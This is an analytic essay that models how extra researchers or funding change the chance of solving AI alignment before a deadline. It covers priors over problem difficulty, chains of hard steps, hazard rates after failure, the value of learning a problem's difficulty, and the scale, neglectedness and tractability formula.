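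In his other example, people already know a slow, repetitive method that will take 100,000 units of effort, and they hope to find a quicker one. Returns are roughly logarithmic while they search, but there is a large chance that they will succeed only at 100,000 units, so extra effort becomes far more valuable as the total approaches that figure.

A problem may also be impossible, but both the Pareto distribution and the box imply that enough effort will always succeed. He told a reader who raised this to multiply the value of working on the problem by p, the probability that it is solvable. That works for a decision made today, but p falls as failures accumulate. If the mathematicians start out 80 per cent sure that a proof exists, they should be only 67 per cent sure after using up half of the box without finding one. Some people doubt that alignment is solvable at all, so the correction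 could be large.

Another reader asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution, and whether it had done so in any set of solved problems. He replied that the 2013 paper had fuller justifications and that he hadn't really been defending the Pareto. This is fair, since the box doesn't depend on it, but the reader had asked for data and the paper's justifications are mathematical. A survey of solved problems would help only partly, because it would leave out the problems that have so far been too hard for anyone to solve, and these are the ones that make the tail long.

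The model also assumes a single problem. Cotton-Barratt developed a separate model for whole fields, but he suggests going back to the single-problem model when one discovery matters far more than the next biggest. If alignment is all-or-nothing, the single-problem model is the one to use.

### When returns are better or worse than logarithmic

So far, logarithmic returns have come from uncertainty about how difficult the problem is. They can also come from the way people search for ideas, in which case the result depends on how widely the ideas vary in promise.

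Suppose a researcher thinks of many independent proposals and keeps the best. If the proposals' quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical proposal. That gap grows to 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100, 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Each tenfold increase in effort adds a little less than the last, so returns are slightly worse than logarithmic.

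If the quality of proposals has a power-law tail, returns can be much better. With an exponent of 2, generating a hundred times as many proposals makes the best one about ten times as good. But the researcher has to be able to recognize the best one, and in alignment it is often unclear which proposals work.

Returns can also be worse when lines of work differ widely in promise. Suppose researchers know in advance which lines are most promising, and each line costs the same to pursue but is worth a tenth as much as the one before. If the best line is worth 1, all of them together are worth about 1.11, and the first three provide 99.9 per cent of that. Exactly logarithmic returns require an intermediate case, such as a search in which each stage costs twice as much as the last and brings the same gain.

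These results are about the quality of the best idea or the total value of the work, whereas P is the chance of passing a threshold. To connect them, suppose alignment needs one proposal that meets a certain standard. If each proposal has a small chance q of meeting it, the chance of success after n proposals is about 1 − e^(−nq), which is the formula for a single hard step. This chance grows almost linearly with n at first, then levels off as success becomes nearly certain. It grows logarithmically over a wide range only if nobody knows the order of magnitude of q.

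Proposals are rarely independent, because they share the difficulty of the problem. In Wu's model, each approach is either valid or flawed, the problem is either easy or hard, and the researcher knows neither. A failed attempt may mean that the approach is flawed or that a valid approach needs more time. Failure on one approach therefore changes the researcher's estimate of every other approach's chances, and the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A researcher who knew the difficulty would never benefit from returning to an abandoned approach.

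## What changes when the number of hard steps is itself uncertain?

Nobody knows the number of hard steps, n, for alignment. Even for evolution, with billions of years of history to study, Hanson and colleagues estimate about four hard steps so far based on how much longer Earth can support complex life, but about twelve based on how long life took to appear.

The number of hard steps needs its own prior because an estimate of the total effort doesn't determine it. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that solving P versus NP would take 6,000 to 60,000. These ranges overlap, but most of the steam engine work was boiler inspection, which depends more on diligence than luck, while P versus NP requires ideas that very few people are equipped to look for. The post expresses doubt that alignment depends on such ideas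 but doesn't rule it out.

### Averaging over the number of steps

Let p(n) be the probability that exactly n hard steps remain, and let x again be the number of ideas the field expects to produce by the deadline. If the field knew n, its chance of success would be the Erlang chance, Pₙ(x). Since it doesn't, its overall chance is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

P(x) = p(1)·P₁(x) + p(2)·P₂(x) + p(3)·P₃(x) + …

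Putting the average number of steps into the Erlang formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the mathematicians are 99 per cent sure that their proof needs five ideas, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that it needs only one. They expect to have 0.1 ideas by the deadline. If the proof needs five ideas, their chance of finishing in time is about 1 in 13 million. When the chances of success in the two cases are weighted by how likely each case is, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,050, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the proof needs only one idea.

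Uncertainty about the number of hard steps changes the early-time power law. While x is small, every additional step makes success far less likely, so the smallest n with a non-negligible probability sets the exponent. The mathematicians' elasticity is about 1, although they are nearly certain that they face five steps. The power law fails when one adds up cases that differ in the number of steps, although Hanson and colleagues point out that it holds when one adds up many planets on which the steps differ in difficulty.

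The marginal chance comes from the same kind of averaging. When n steps remain, the chance that the field finishes exactly one idea short is e^(−x) · x^(n−1)/(n−1)!. Averaging this over the prior gives the marginal chance per additional expected idea:

P′(x) = e^(−x) × [p(1) + p(2)·x + p(3)·x²/2! + p(4)·x³/3! + …]

The marginal chance is the prior probability that the field needs exactly one more idea than it will find without help, averaged over the number of ideas it might find.

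The formula has no term for n = 0. If no hard steps remain, the solution will come anyway, so that possibility raises the chance of success but not the value of adding a newcomer. A newcomer also adds nothing if the problem is insoluble. Someone who assigns these two possibilities a combined probability of 30 per cent should therefore multiply the marginal chances below by 0.7.

### Three priors

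Suppose every number of steps from 1 to N is equally likely, so that p(n) = 1/N. The sum becomes

P′(x) = (1/N) × e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(N−1)/(N−1)!]

The marginal chance of success is 1/N multiplied by the chance that the field finds fewer than N ideas, where N is the upper limit on the number of hard steps. While x, the expected number of ideas, is well below N, the second factor is close to 1, so the marginal chance stays at about 1/N and returns are linear. If N is 20 and each researcher can expect to have one idea by the deadline, the first and tenth researchers each add 5 percentage points. The gain falls only as the team's size nears N, and the twentieth researcher adds 2.6 points.

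For any known number of steps, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. The steep part of the curve comes at a different level of effort for each number of steps. Under a flat prior, each number is equally probable, so the average of the curves is a straight line.

A flat prior up to 1,000 would put 90 per cent of the probability above 100 steps. Somebody who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of n might prefer a prior proportional to 1/n. This is the log-uniform prior again, applied to steps instead of researcher-years, and it also needs an upper limit N, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. Let c be 1 divided by that sum up to N. Dividing each term by n turns (n−1)! into n!, so while x is well below N,

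P′(x) = c × e^(−x) × [1 + x/2! + x²/3! + …] = c × (1 − e^(−x))/x

The last step follows because the bracket sums to (e^x − 1)/x. Once x is above about 3, e^(−x) hardly matters and the marginal chance is close to c/x. Returns are then logarithmic, and each doubling of effort adds c × ln 2 to the chance of success. With N at 100, going from 5 expected ideas to 10 adds about 13 percentage points, and so does going from 10 to 20. A chain of hard steps can therefore produce the same logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt derived for a single problem of unknown difficulty.

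The *geometric* prior suits somebody who thinks that each new idea has the same chance q of being the last one needed, however many have come before. Then p(n) = q(1−q)^(n−1), and

P′(x) = q × e^(−x) × [1 + (1−q)x + (1−q)²x²/2! + …] = q × e^(−qx)

because the bracket adds up to e^((1−q)x). The chance of success is 1 − e^(−qx), which is the formula for a single hard step that people complete at q times the rate of ideas. The hazard rate is constant.

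The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) explains why without algebra. In its example, a person waits for an award that arrives after a series of random delays, with a draw after each delay to decide whether it was the last. The time already spent waiting does not help predict how much of the current delay is left or how many more delays will follow. The total wait is therefore memoryless, and the exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with that property.

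If q is 0.1, the group needs ten ideas on average. If it expects to find only one by the deadline, its chance of success is 9.5 per cent. A group with the same expectation that knew it needed exactly ten ideas would have a chance of about 1 in 9 million.

### Which cases supply the value

Each term in the formula for the marginal chance corresponds to one possible number of steps, and the larger the term, the more that case adds to the value of extra work. Under the flat prior, the terms follow the distribution of one plus the number of ideas the field finds without help, which is a Poisson variable with mean x. The value therefore comes from cases where the number of steps is close to the number the field will complete by the deadline.

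Under the same flat prior from 1 to 20, a team that expects to have ten ideas has a 50 per cent overall chance of success.

| Steps needed | Prior | Average chance of success in these cases | Share of the overall chance of success | Share of the marginal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 25% | 99% | 50% | 3% |
| 6 to 10 | 25% | 76% | 38% | 43% |
| 11 to 15 | 25% | 23% | 11% | 46% |
| 16 to 20 | 25% | 2% | 1% | 8% |

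Half of the team's chance of success comes from cases where the problem needs five steps or fewer, but those cases account for only 3 per cent of the expected benefit of adding a researcher. A researcher choosing what to work on should therefore plan mainly for cases with around eleven steps. An approach that helps only if one step is missing will mostly help where the others would have succeeded anyway. If the field doubled in size, and the prior extended far enough, the researcher should plan mainly for cases with about twenty-one steps.

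The other two priors give almost the same answer. With x at 10, the average number of steps, weighted by contribution to the marginal chance, is 10 under both the 1/n prior and the geometric prior with q = 0.1. The same cases matter whichever prior is used, but their probability depends on the prior.

If the prior is smooth, the marginal chance per expected idea is close to the prior probability that n, the number of steps left, is about x, the number the field is going to complete. Someone valuing a researcher today can therefore estimate that probability without settling the whole prior, though it may be no easier to judge.

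The shortcut fails when the prior has spikes, as with the mathematicians who are 99 per cent sure they need five ideas. If they expect to have one idea by the deadline, the shortcut uses their probability for one or two steps, so it puts the marginal chance at 1 per cent at most. The true figure is 1.9 per cent. The one-step case accounts for 64 per cent of their chance of success, but the five-step case accounts for 80 per cent of the marginal chance.

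### How much the steps themselves determine

Whether returns to effort will increase, stay level or diminish depends mostly on the prior over the number of hard steps. A funder can't work it out just from knowing that there are hard steps.

Nguyen (2026), in *Approximation by mixtures of multivariate Erlang distributions*, proves a theorem from the mathematics of insurance. It states that mixtures of Erlang distributions with a common rate can approximate practically any distribution of waiting times as closely as one likes. To build such a mixture, one cuts the desired curve for the difficulty into narrow slices and assumes steps whose average size is the width of one slice. The probability in the fifth slice, for example, goes to the case in which exactly five steps remain. The mixture approaches the curve as the slices get narrower.

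With slices of a given width, the mixture is a blurred copy of the curve. The blur comes from luck in the timing of the steps, and Nguyen gives a formula for it. Near a total of 1,000 researcher-years, the blur is about 320 researcher-years if the average step takes 100, and about 32 if it takes one. Cotton-Barratt's fixed threshold leaves out this luck, so it is a good approximation for a problem with many small steps but a poor one for a problem with three steps, where the blur is more than half of the total.

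However, steps that small are no longer hard. If every step is hard, x is below 1 and only the first few terms of the formula matter. The chance of success is then roughly p(1) × x, so returns are close to linear unless p(1) is tiny. Someone who believes in a long chain of hard steps should therefore expect steep returns only if they are almost certain that the chain isn't short.

Power-law tails are also difficult to get from the steps alone. *Inhomogeneous phase–type distributions and heavy tails* (2018) notes that a mixture of Erlang distributions needs very many steps to approximate a Pareto tail, and even then does so poorly. If the rate of ideas is known and n has an upper limit, the chance of continued failure eventually falls roughly exponentially.

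Without an upper limit, one prior gives such a tail exactly. Let p(n) = 1/(n(n+1)), which puts 50 per cent on one step, 17 per cent on two, 8 per cent on three and so on. The chance that more than k steps remain is 1/(k+1), and averaging this over the number of ideas found gives a chance of failure of

(1 − e^(−x))/x

Ord obtained the same formula for a single hard step with a constant but unknown hazard rate, equally likely to be anything up to some maximum. So a chain with an unknown number of steps and a known rate can have exactly the same distribution of completion times as one step with an unknown rate.

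n counts only the steps that remain, which may be few even if the total is large. When Davidson modelled AGI as requiring several independent achievements, going from one achievement to a hundred raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent. The increase was small partly because Davidson held the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed. The model also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing, so 99 of the hundred could already have been complete. Davidson wrote that perhaps the most interesting extension of the model would be to allow for uncertainty about the number of achievements.

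### When the rate of ideas is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the field knows how often it has ideas. In Wu's model, this rate is unknown but has only two possible values. The rate can also be unknown in a chain of steps, and the algebra is easier with a continuous range of rates than with two.

Let *r* be the number of ideas per researcher-year and *t* the total effort. A convenient prior for *r* is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). It roughly describes the beliefs of someone who started out ignorant about *r* and then saw *a* ideas arrive in *b* researcher-years.

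For a known rate, the Erlang density of the completion time is proportional to r^n × t^(n−1) × e^(−rt). Multiplying it by the prior for r collects the powers of r into r^(n+a−1) and the exponentials into e^(−(b+t)r). Adding up over all possible rates then leaves

density of t ∝ t^(n−1) / (b + t)^(n+a)

When t is much smaller than b, the denominator barely changes and the density grows as t^(n−1), so the chance of success grows as t^n, the early-time power law. When t is much larger than b, the density falls as 1/t^(a+1), so the chance of continued failure falls as 1/t^a, a power-law tail with shape a.

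One formula thus covers both families of model, with the number of steps setting the early exponent and what people know about the rate setting the tail's exponent. Adding steps makes the tail larger but doesn't change its exponent, while seeing more ideas arrive makes the tail thinner.

If a is 1, the chance of success has a very simple form:

P(t) = (t / (t + b))^n

Suppose the mathematicians need three ideas and expect, on average, one per 100 researcher-years, so that b is 100.

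| Total effort t, in researcher-years | Chance of success | Elasticity | Percentage points from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075% | 2.7 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Doubling the work from 10 to 20 researcher-years multiplies the chance of success by about six. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 roughly halves the chance of failure, from 2.9 to 1.5 per cent. The same group would look like a chain of hard steps to someone who studied it early and like a single problem of unknown difficulty to someone who studied it late.

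Diminishing returns also set in sooner when the rate is unknown. With three steps and a known rate, each researcher-year adds more to the chance of success than the last until that chance reaches 32 per cent. Under this prior for the rate, returns start to diminish at 12.5 per cent with three steps, and below 14 per cent with any number of steps.

If both n and the rate r are unknown, we have to average over n as well as r. If beliefs about n and r are independent, the chance of success is p(1)·s + p(2)·s² + p(3)·s³ + …, where s = t/(t + b). They may not be independent, since somebody who counts smaller advances as steps will estimate both more steps and a higher rate.

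With the flat prior, the sum is close to t/(N × b) as long as t/b is well below N, so returns are still linear. With the 1/n prior, the sum is close to c × ln(1 + t/b), so returns are still logarithmic. This is because averaging a straight line over different rates gives another straight line, and averaging a logarithm over different rates mostly shifts it up or down.

With the geometric prior, the hazard rate is no longer constant. Summing over the possible numbers of steps gives a t/(t + b/q) chance of a proof within t researcher-years, a distribution that has a power-law tail with shape 1. With b at 100 and q at 0.1, the mathematicians have a 50 per cent chance of a proof within 1,000 researcher-years and a 91 per cent chance within 10,000. Their chances would be the same if they needed only one idea and their expected rate was one idea per 1,000 researcher-years.

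## What does the lack of a solution so far show?

The lack of a solution to alignment may be a sign that the problem is very hard, or that the field has done much of the work and will finish soon. Which reading is right depends on whether the prior implies a hazard rate that rises or falls as failures accumulate.

### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Suppose the mathematicians find ideas at a known rate of one per 100 researcher-years and know that their proof needs three, but can't tell how many they already have until the whole proof comes together. Their hazard rate is the rate of ideas multiplied by the probability that they have exactly two. It starts at zero, reaches 0.2 per cent per researcher-year after 100 researcher-years without a proof, and climbs towards 1 per cent, because the longer they fail, the more likely it is that only one idea is missing.

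The geometric prior gives each idea a 10 per cent chance of being the last one needed. Under this prior, failure never changes beliefs about how many ideas remain, so the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent.

With a Pareto prior of shape 1, the chance of a proof in the next researcher-year falls from 1 per cent after 100 researcher-years without one to 0.1 per cent after 1,000. The table gives the chance of a proof within the next 100 researcher-years in each case.

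| Researcher-years without a proof | Three ideas needed | Geometric prior | Pareto prior, shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 300 | 44% | 9.5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 9.5% | 9% |

After 1,000 researcher-years without a proof, the median remaining effort is 84 researcher-years if the proof needs three ideas, 693 under the geometric prior and 1,000 under the Pareto prior.

The Pareto figure is less gloomy than it sounds, because it refers to effort, which can double quickly in a growing field. A field that has long grown by 25 per cent a year doubles its total effort about every three years, so the Pareto prior gives it an even chance of success within the next three years, however long it has existed. This forecast depends on counting past effort correctly, and rough estimates of past effort on alignment differ by a factor of seven or more.

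*Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) models these patterns by treating an event as the end point of a process that moves between states, sometimes backwards. If the process starts far from the end, the hazard rate rises. If it starts close to the end, the hazard rate falls, and from an intermediate distance it rises and then falls. The death rate after a heart attack is high at first and then drops sharply, and the paper suggests this could be because patients start one step from death and those who don't die soon tend to move away from it. Alignment could behave similarly if techniques stop working on more capable models. A field that was once one step from a solution, and still hasn't found it, may well have moved further from it.

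### How far to trust a rising hazard

The hazard rate may not keep rising if the mathematicians are unsure how often ideas come. If they still need three ideas and use the earlier prior, which expects one per 100 researcher-years, the hazard rate peaks at 0.22 per cent after about 135 researcher-years. By 1,000 it has dropped to 0.08 per cent, because so much failure suggests that ideas come more slowly than they had thought. *Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival* (Finkelstein and Cha, 2025) describes the same pattern in mixed populations, where the failure rate of every group rises but the overall rate rises and then falls. In Davidson's models of AGI as several independent achievements, the annual chance of reaching AGI also starts very low, climbs and then slowly declines.

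Long failure is also evidence against the three-idea model. If three ideas at the known rate were enough, the mathematicians would have had only a 0.3 per cent chance of failing for 1,000 researcher-years, compared with 37 per cent under the geometric prior. If they had given the two models equal weight at the start, they would now be 99 per cent sure of the geometric one. So hardly anybody should end up believing the 56 per cent in the table's last row, or concluding after a very long search that success must be close, because both beliefs rely on a model that the search has mostly discredited.

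The firmer an estimate is, the less a given failure should change it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's method, compares two people who both start by estimating a 1 in 100 chance of success per year. The first is as confident in that estimate as somebody who has seen one success in 100 attempts, and the second as somebody who has seen ten in 1,000. After 100 years of failure, the first person's estimate drops to 1 in 200 and the second's only to 1 in 110.

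### The possibility that there is no solution

Failure also makes it more likely that the problem has no solution, as it did in the log-uniform box. Let p be the probability that a solution exists, and a the chance that a single attempt finds it if it does. After k failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability

p·a·(1 − a)^k / [1 − p + p·(1 − a)^k]

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses this formula for a software agent searching old records for a specification that may not be there. If the mathematicians are 80 per cent sure that a proof exists and each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of finding it if it does, their first attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. After eight failures, they should be only 29 per cent sure that a proof exists, and the next attempt has a 7 per cent chance of succeeding.

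The possibility that no proof exists can turn a rising hazard rate into a falling one. If the group that needs three ideas and knows its rate starts with a 20 per cent prior probability that no proof exists, the hazard rate peaks at 0.33 per cent after about 300 researcher-years. After 1,000 it is below 0.01 per cent, and the group should be 99 per cent sure that the conjecture has no proof. If the group doesn't know its rate, it should be only about 50 per cent sure, because slow progress could also explain the failure.

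The lack of a solution so far should raise the probability of impossibility most for people who expected early success. Davidson gave a 20 per cent prior probability to AGI being impossible, then updated on the failure to build it between 1956 and 2020. If the first year of research had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of impossibility rose only to 21 per cent, but if that chance was 1 in 10, it rose to 67 per cent. Davidson took such large updates as a reason to reject the high first-year chances. Likewise, someone who always expected alignment to take a century of work learns little about whether it is possible from a first decade or two without a solution.

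A failed attempt can also make the next one more promising. Suppose the group is 80 per cent sure that the problem is solvable and that, if it is, exactly one of ten equally likely approaches will work. Each approach has an 8 per cent chance of working. After five have failed, each remaining approach has a 13 per cent chance, even though the group is now less sure that the problem is solvable. Search planners use the same logic at sea. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how they divide an area into cells, recalculate the probability that each cell contains the wreckage after each failed search, and use the results to plan the next one.

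In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2025) model a researcher who tries the cheapest approaches first, with the cost of the remaining ones rising without limit. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before success, even though there may be nothing to find. The researcher only slows down as the approaches get more expensive. Benkert and Letina warn funders against abandoning a project just because it has gone on for a long time.

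Whether this applies to alignment depends on whether failed approaches use up a limited list. If everyone agreed on the possible approaches, each clear failure would raise the chances of the others. But nobody has such a list, and people keep proposing new approaches. If the supply is endless, ruling out five leaves just as many to try, and failure is mainly discouraging. A failure is also weaker evidence if the approach was poorly tested. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* points out that planners often have to guess how well their sensors would have detected the object, and that a failed search with a bad sensor is weak evidence about whether the object was there.

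### What milestones add

Mathematicians who can recognise the ideas their proof needs as they find them know much more than those who know only that they haven't finished. Suppose again that the proof needs three ideas, found at a known rate of one per 100 researcher-years, and that 300 researcher-years of work haven't produced it. If the mathematicians can't tell how many of the ideas they have found, their chance of finishing within the next 300 researcher-years is 85 per cent. If they know they have found two, it is 95 per cent, and if they know they have found none, it is 58 per cent.

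Milestones also help to estimate the rate when it is unknown. A group that starts out as if it had seen one idea in 100 researcher-years, and then recognises four more in the next 400, has in effect seen five in 500, so it should still expect one per 100. If it had recognised none in those 400, it should expect one per 500. This inference assumes that the steps have something in common. In Davidson's model of AGI, the difficulty of each achievement is independent of the others, so we learn nothing about a third by finding that two were easy. Davidson calls this assumption of independence fairly unrealistic.

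The number of ideas still to come is another matter. Here is what four recognised ideas imply under three of the priors from earlier:

- If every total from 1 to 20 was equally likely, the average number remaining falls from 10.5 to 8.5.
- Under the geometric prior with a 10 per cent chance that each idea is the last, the average number remaining is still ten.
- If the probability of needing n ideas was 1/(n(n+1)), the group started with an even chance of needing more than one. It now has an even chance of needing more than five further ideas.

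The same progress can therefore mean that a solution is nearer, no nearer or further away. A list of past achievements isn't enough to tell which, because people need evidence about the total number of hard steps, such as a proof outline with identifiable gaps.

People may also count steps that the solution didn't need. Suppose the mathematicians know their proof needs five ideas and believe they have found four in 400 researcher-years. They expect to find one idea per 100 researcher-years and need only one more, so they put their chance of finishing within the next 200 researcher-years at 86 per cent. If two of the four turn out to be irrelevant, they have been finding useful ideas at half the rate they thought and need three more, so their chance is only 8 per cent. The estimate changes this much because the miscount affects both the rate and the number of ideas remaining. Alignment researchers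 could easily make this mistake because it is hard to tell which methods will last.

### A bad approach or a hard problem?

In Wu's model, failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. The model also shows when a researcher should return to an old approach and when to start a new one.

The researcher can think of a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Whether one approach is valid doesn't depend on the others, but the problem's difficulty affects them all. Work on a valid approach produces a solution at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy, while work on a flawed approach never does. The researcher has a fixed amount of effort to divide among approaches at each moment and prefers an earlier solution to a later one.

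A researcher who knows how hard the problem is will never return to an abandoned approach, and so should give every approach the same fixed amount of time. That time should be longer if new approaches cost more or if valid ones take longer to succeed.

In one of Wu's examples with unknown difficulty, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes on average half a unit of time if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The researcher should spend 1.06 units on the first approach and 1.06 on a second, then divide their effort between the two until time 2.25 before starting a third.

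Applying Bayes' rule to this example shows why it is worth returning to the first approach. After the first approach has failed for 1.06 units, the probability that it is valid has dropped from 75 to 41 per cent, and the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. When the second approach fails as well, the probability of a hard problem rises to 69 per cent. A hard problem would partly explain why the first approach failed, so the probability that it is valid goes back up to 43 per cent. The first approach hasn't become more likely to succeed soon, because a valid approach is slower on a hard problem. But a new approach has become less promising, and starting one takes resources, so it is better to give the old ones more time.

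As more approaches fail, the researcher should spend longer on each one before starting another. They should eventually stop adding approaches if a hard problem is impossible, but never if it is merely slow. In the slow case, after enough work without success, the existing approaches are probably all flawed, and the researcher learns nothing about the problem's difficulty from working on a flawed approach. Their estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back towards its starting point, and a new approach becomes worth trying again.

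The model also implies that a field's total effort is a poor measure of how strongly its failure suggests that the problem is hard. With the same numbers, suppose a researcher has spent 4.24 units of effort without success. If all of it went into one approach, the probability that the problem is hard is 51 per cent, hardly more than at the start. If it was divided equally among four approaches, the probability is 83 per cent. Past failure is therefore stronger evidence that alignment is hard if the failed attempts were varied. Narrow search is a real risk, because Wu finds that researchers who bear the cost of new ideas but get only part of the reward try fewer approaches than their funders would want.

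Wu shows that the main result still holds when valid approaches differ in speed, as long as it is best to spend longer on each approach when the problem is harder. But the model has a single breakthrough, which the researcher recognises immediately. In a chain of hard steps, an approach might produce one necessary step and then stall, and dropping it would be a mistake because that step is part of the solution.

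### When is it worth finding out how hard the problem is?

Some people argue that finding out how hard alignment is may be more valuable than trying to solve it. If alignment is fairly easy, they expect AI companies to do much of the necessary work anyway. If it is extremely hard, they think direct work will probably not succeed in time, and the best hope is to persuade governments and companies to delay. They also think showing that a problem is hard may be much easier than solving it, since the relevant failures might appear in small systems that are safe to study.

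Information of this kind is valuable only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a funder can pay for work on the mathematicians' conjecture or on another problem whose solution is worth just as much. The conjecture is equally likely to be easy or hard. Work on it would raise the chance of a proof by 20 percentage points if it is easy, but by only one point if it is hard. Work on the other problem would raise the chance of a solution by five points. Without more information, the funder should choose the conjecture, for an average gain of 10.5 points. If the funder could find out the difficulty first, they would switch to the other problem if the conjecture were hard, and the average gain would be 12.5 points. The information is therefore worth two points. If gains are proportional to the amount of work, it would be worth giving up as much as 16 per cent of the budget to get it. But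 if the other problem offered a gain of only half a point, the funder would choose the conjecture either way, and the information would be worth nothing.

Imperfect information can be worth far less. If a test is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the conjecture is easy or hard, the gain drops from two points to 0.1. At 70 per cent the gain is zero, because the conjecture is still the better choice even when the test result is "hard".

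A test's value depends more on the kind of errors it makes than on its overall accuracy. A test that detects only 40 per cent of hard problems but never misclassifies an easy one as hard is also right 70 per cent of the time, yet it is worth 0.8 points. Research on small AI systems might resemble this test. Convincingly showing that alignment methods fail for some general reason would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, but finding no such failure would be weak evidence of safety, because the problem might appear only in more capable systems.

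Direct work on a problem also provides information about whether it can be solved. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagined an engineer who could win a prize for designing a bridge under harsh constraints. The engineer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that such a bridge is possible, and that a certain period of failed work would reduce this to less than 10 per cent. For failure to lower the estimate that far, the period must have more than a one-in-six chance of producing the design. The engineer should therefore try if the period costs less than a sixth of the prize, even if working until success would cost far more than the prize. A separate study of whether the bridge is possible is worth paying for only if it is cheaper or more conclusive than trying to design it.

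The case for studying difficulty is stronger in alignment than in mathematics because more depends on the answer. Mathematicians who learn that a conjecture has no proof save only the effort they would have spent on it, but developers who learned that nobody could align a very capable system in time would have a reason not to build it. This information could be worth more than any direct work that would probably have failed, but only if it comes before they build the system and the people who can stop it are convinced. If the developers would go ahead regardless, researchers could still use the information to choose what to work on, and its value would then be closer to that of the funder's two points.

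## How does a chance of success become an expected value for one more researcher?

In the proof example, the newcomer's year was worth the prize multiplied by the marginal chance. More commonly, a discovery is useful whenever it comes. Cotton-Barratt derived a different estimate for that case in his 2014 essay on cost-effectiveness, and only two of the estimate's inputs have to change to fit alignment.

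### What an extra dollar buys

Suppose the world will spend R(n) dollars on a problem in year n. An extra dollar now means that researchers reach any given total slightly sooner. If they would have found the solution in year n, the dollar brings it forward by 1/R(n) of a year. With spending at $5 billion a year, that is about six milliseconds. If having the solution for a year is worth B, the gain is B/R(n). Let p(n) be the chance that the solution comes in year n. Averaging over the possible years gives

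value of a dollar = p(0) × B/R(0) + p(1) × B/R(1) + p(2) × B/R(2) + …

Cotton-Barratt simplifies this by assuming that other funders don't react, that funding grows at a constant rate f, and that the difficulty has a log-uniform prior between z, the total spent so far, and some limit y. He also assumes that B has the same present value in every year, which is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy.

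With steady growth, total spending grows at the rate f too, so each year covers an equal slice of the log-uniform box. If p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y, the chance of success in any one year is about p × f / ln(y/z). The terms 1/R(0), 1/R(1) and so on shrink as budgets grow, and they add up to about 1/(f × R(0)). Multiplying the two makes f cancel:

value of a dollar ≈ p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

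Faster growth makes an early solution more likely but also makes today's dollar a smaller part of later budgets, and these effects offset each other.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on nuclear fusion, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that success has a 50 per cent chance of coming by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so a dollar returns 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22. He takes this as a sign that the world may be spending far too little on fusion, and as a reason to redo the calculation with better numbers. With the other inputs unchanged, the return would fall to one dollar per dollar at a budget of about $109 billion a year.

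The extra dollar also saves somebody else a dollar later, because a solved problem needs no more funding. For fusion, this adds only about nine cents to the $22 if funding growth and the interest rate are both 3 per cent and the freed money does 80 per cent as much good elsewhere.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had been comparing causes informally by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same three parts, though he hadn't set out to reproduce this scheme. B is the scale, 1/R(0) is the neglectedness, and p/ln(y/z) is the tractability, which had been the hardest of the three to quantify.

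He argues that tractability usually matters least, because the logarithm shrinks the effect of any mistake about y. If fusion had its 50 per cent chance only after a ten-thousandfold increase in spending, instead of a hundredfold one, the return would drop from $22 to $11. A hundredfold mistake about B would change the return a hundredfold. The logarithm does not limit the error if the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or if success is out of reach at close to current effort, like sending people to other stars.

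Scale and neglectedness have to be measured for the same problem, which is easy to get wrong when the problem is as loosely defined as alignment. Suppose someone takes the scale to be the value of preventing every kind of AI catastrophe, but measures neglectedness by counting only people who call themselves alignment researchers. The estimated value of one more researcher will be too high, because security engineers, regulators and others also work to prevent some of those catastrophes.

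It can also be a mistake to average the three factors separately and then multiply. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles you get. One pays $1,000, but you have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1, and you will almost certainly solve it. The hour is worth about $1 whichever puzzle you get, but multiplying the average prize (about $500) by your average chance (about 50 per cent) gives $250. Alignment might have the same problem, since the systems that would do the most damage may also be the hardest to align.

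### From a steady benefit to a deadline

If alignment has a deadline and the only aim is to meet it, a solution that comes two years early is worth no more than one that comes the day before. The deadline version of the formula replaces B with V, the value of having a solution in time, and replaces this year's budget with E, the total effort that the field will have made by the deadline:

value of one more researcher-year ≈ p × V / (E × ln(y/x))

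Here x and y are the ends of the log-uniform box, and p is the chance that the difficulty lies inside it at all.

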